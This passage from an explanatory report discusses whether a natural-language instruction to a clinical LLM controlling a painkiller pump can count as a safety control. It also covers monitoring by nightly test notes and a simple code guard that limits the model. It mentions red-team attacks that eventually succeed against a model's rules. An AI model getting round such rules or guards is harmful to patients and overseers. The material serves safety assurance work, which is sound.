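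Even the weaker model halves the number of doses left too high, which is a reason to give the tested model credit in the assurance case. But if the instruction fails completely, the number rises to 30, three times as many as without the model. If this happens once a year, the hospital is still better off with the weaker model than with nurses alone, provided the manufacturer restores the instruction within about ten weeks. Running a fixed set of test notes every night could reveal the failure much sooner, as long as it affects those notes.

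So a manufacturer can have a reasonable case for using the model even if it has none for counting the instruction as a safety control. It could record the measured benefit and ask the regulator to accept the remaining risk openly. *Risk-Stratified Governance for Clinical LLM Use* summarises a scheme by Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues that would keep the most critical uses out of routine care unless they had strong regulatory approval, safety evidence and human override.

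The manufacturer could agree in advance on which tests an updated model must pass. Such plans allow some updates without full reassessment. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* supports them, although British device law does not yet formally provide for them.

Withdrawal is the safest choice if 30 doses left too high are unacceptable and nothing else would catch them. But nurses acting alone still forget 10 times a year. The ethical part of the BIG argument is a suitable place to justify withdrawal, since it weighs the benefits patients would lose against the risks they would avoid.

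Before withdrawing the function, the manufacturer should try to change the design. It could let the model lower the rate but never raise it, and enforce that restriction in ordinary code. If the model fails to act on the nurse's notes, the pump continues at the rate the nurse set, as a pump without the model would. The patient might still get too little pain relief, and the nurses might still become less watchful. A separate breathing monitor would still guard against too much painkiller. It also fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice for systems that engineers do not fully understand, which is to define a safe region with a few external measurements and have a simple guard enforce it.

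### Has anyone credited an instruction?

No published assurance case or assessor's ruling appears to credit an instruction to a model with a stated amount of risk reduction. Companies keep many assurance cases confidential, so an unpublished one may do so.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contains the closest example, a diagram that sketches a safety argument for an advanced AI model. The diagram includes "rules in natural language for the model" among the evidence that the model will not help people make weapons of mass destruction. According to that entry, the rules meant that human testers needed "over X hours" of attacks before one succeeded. The X is a placeholder, so the diagram shows where such evidence might go but gives no evidence for any particular instruction.

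The same paper criticises developers who argue that a model is safe because they found no problems in pre-release testing. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. An assurance case for a pump that rested on an instruction and a set of trials that found no problems would be open to the same criticism.

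A manufacturer that wants to count an instruction as a safety control would have to persuade its assessor without a precedent to cite. FDA gives feedback on safety cases before a formal submission, so a pump manufacturer could ask whether the argument is acceptable before designing a product that depends on it.
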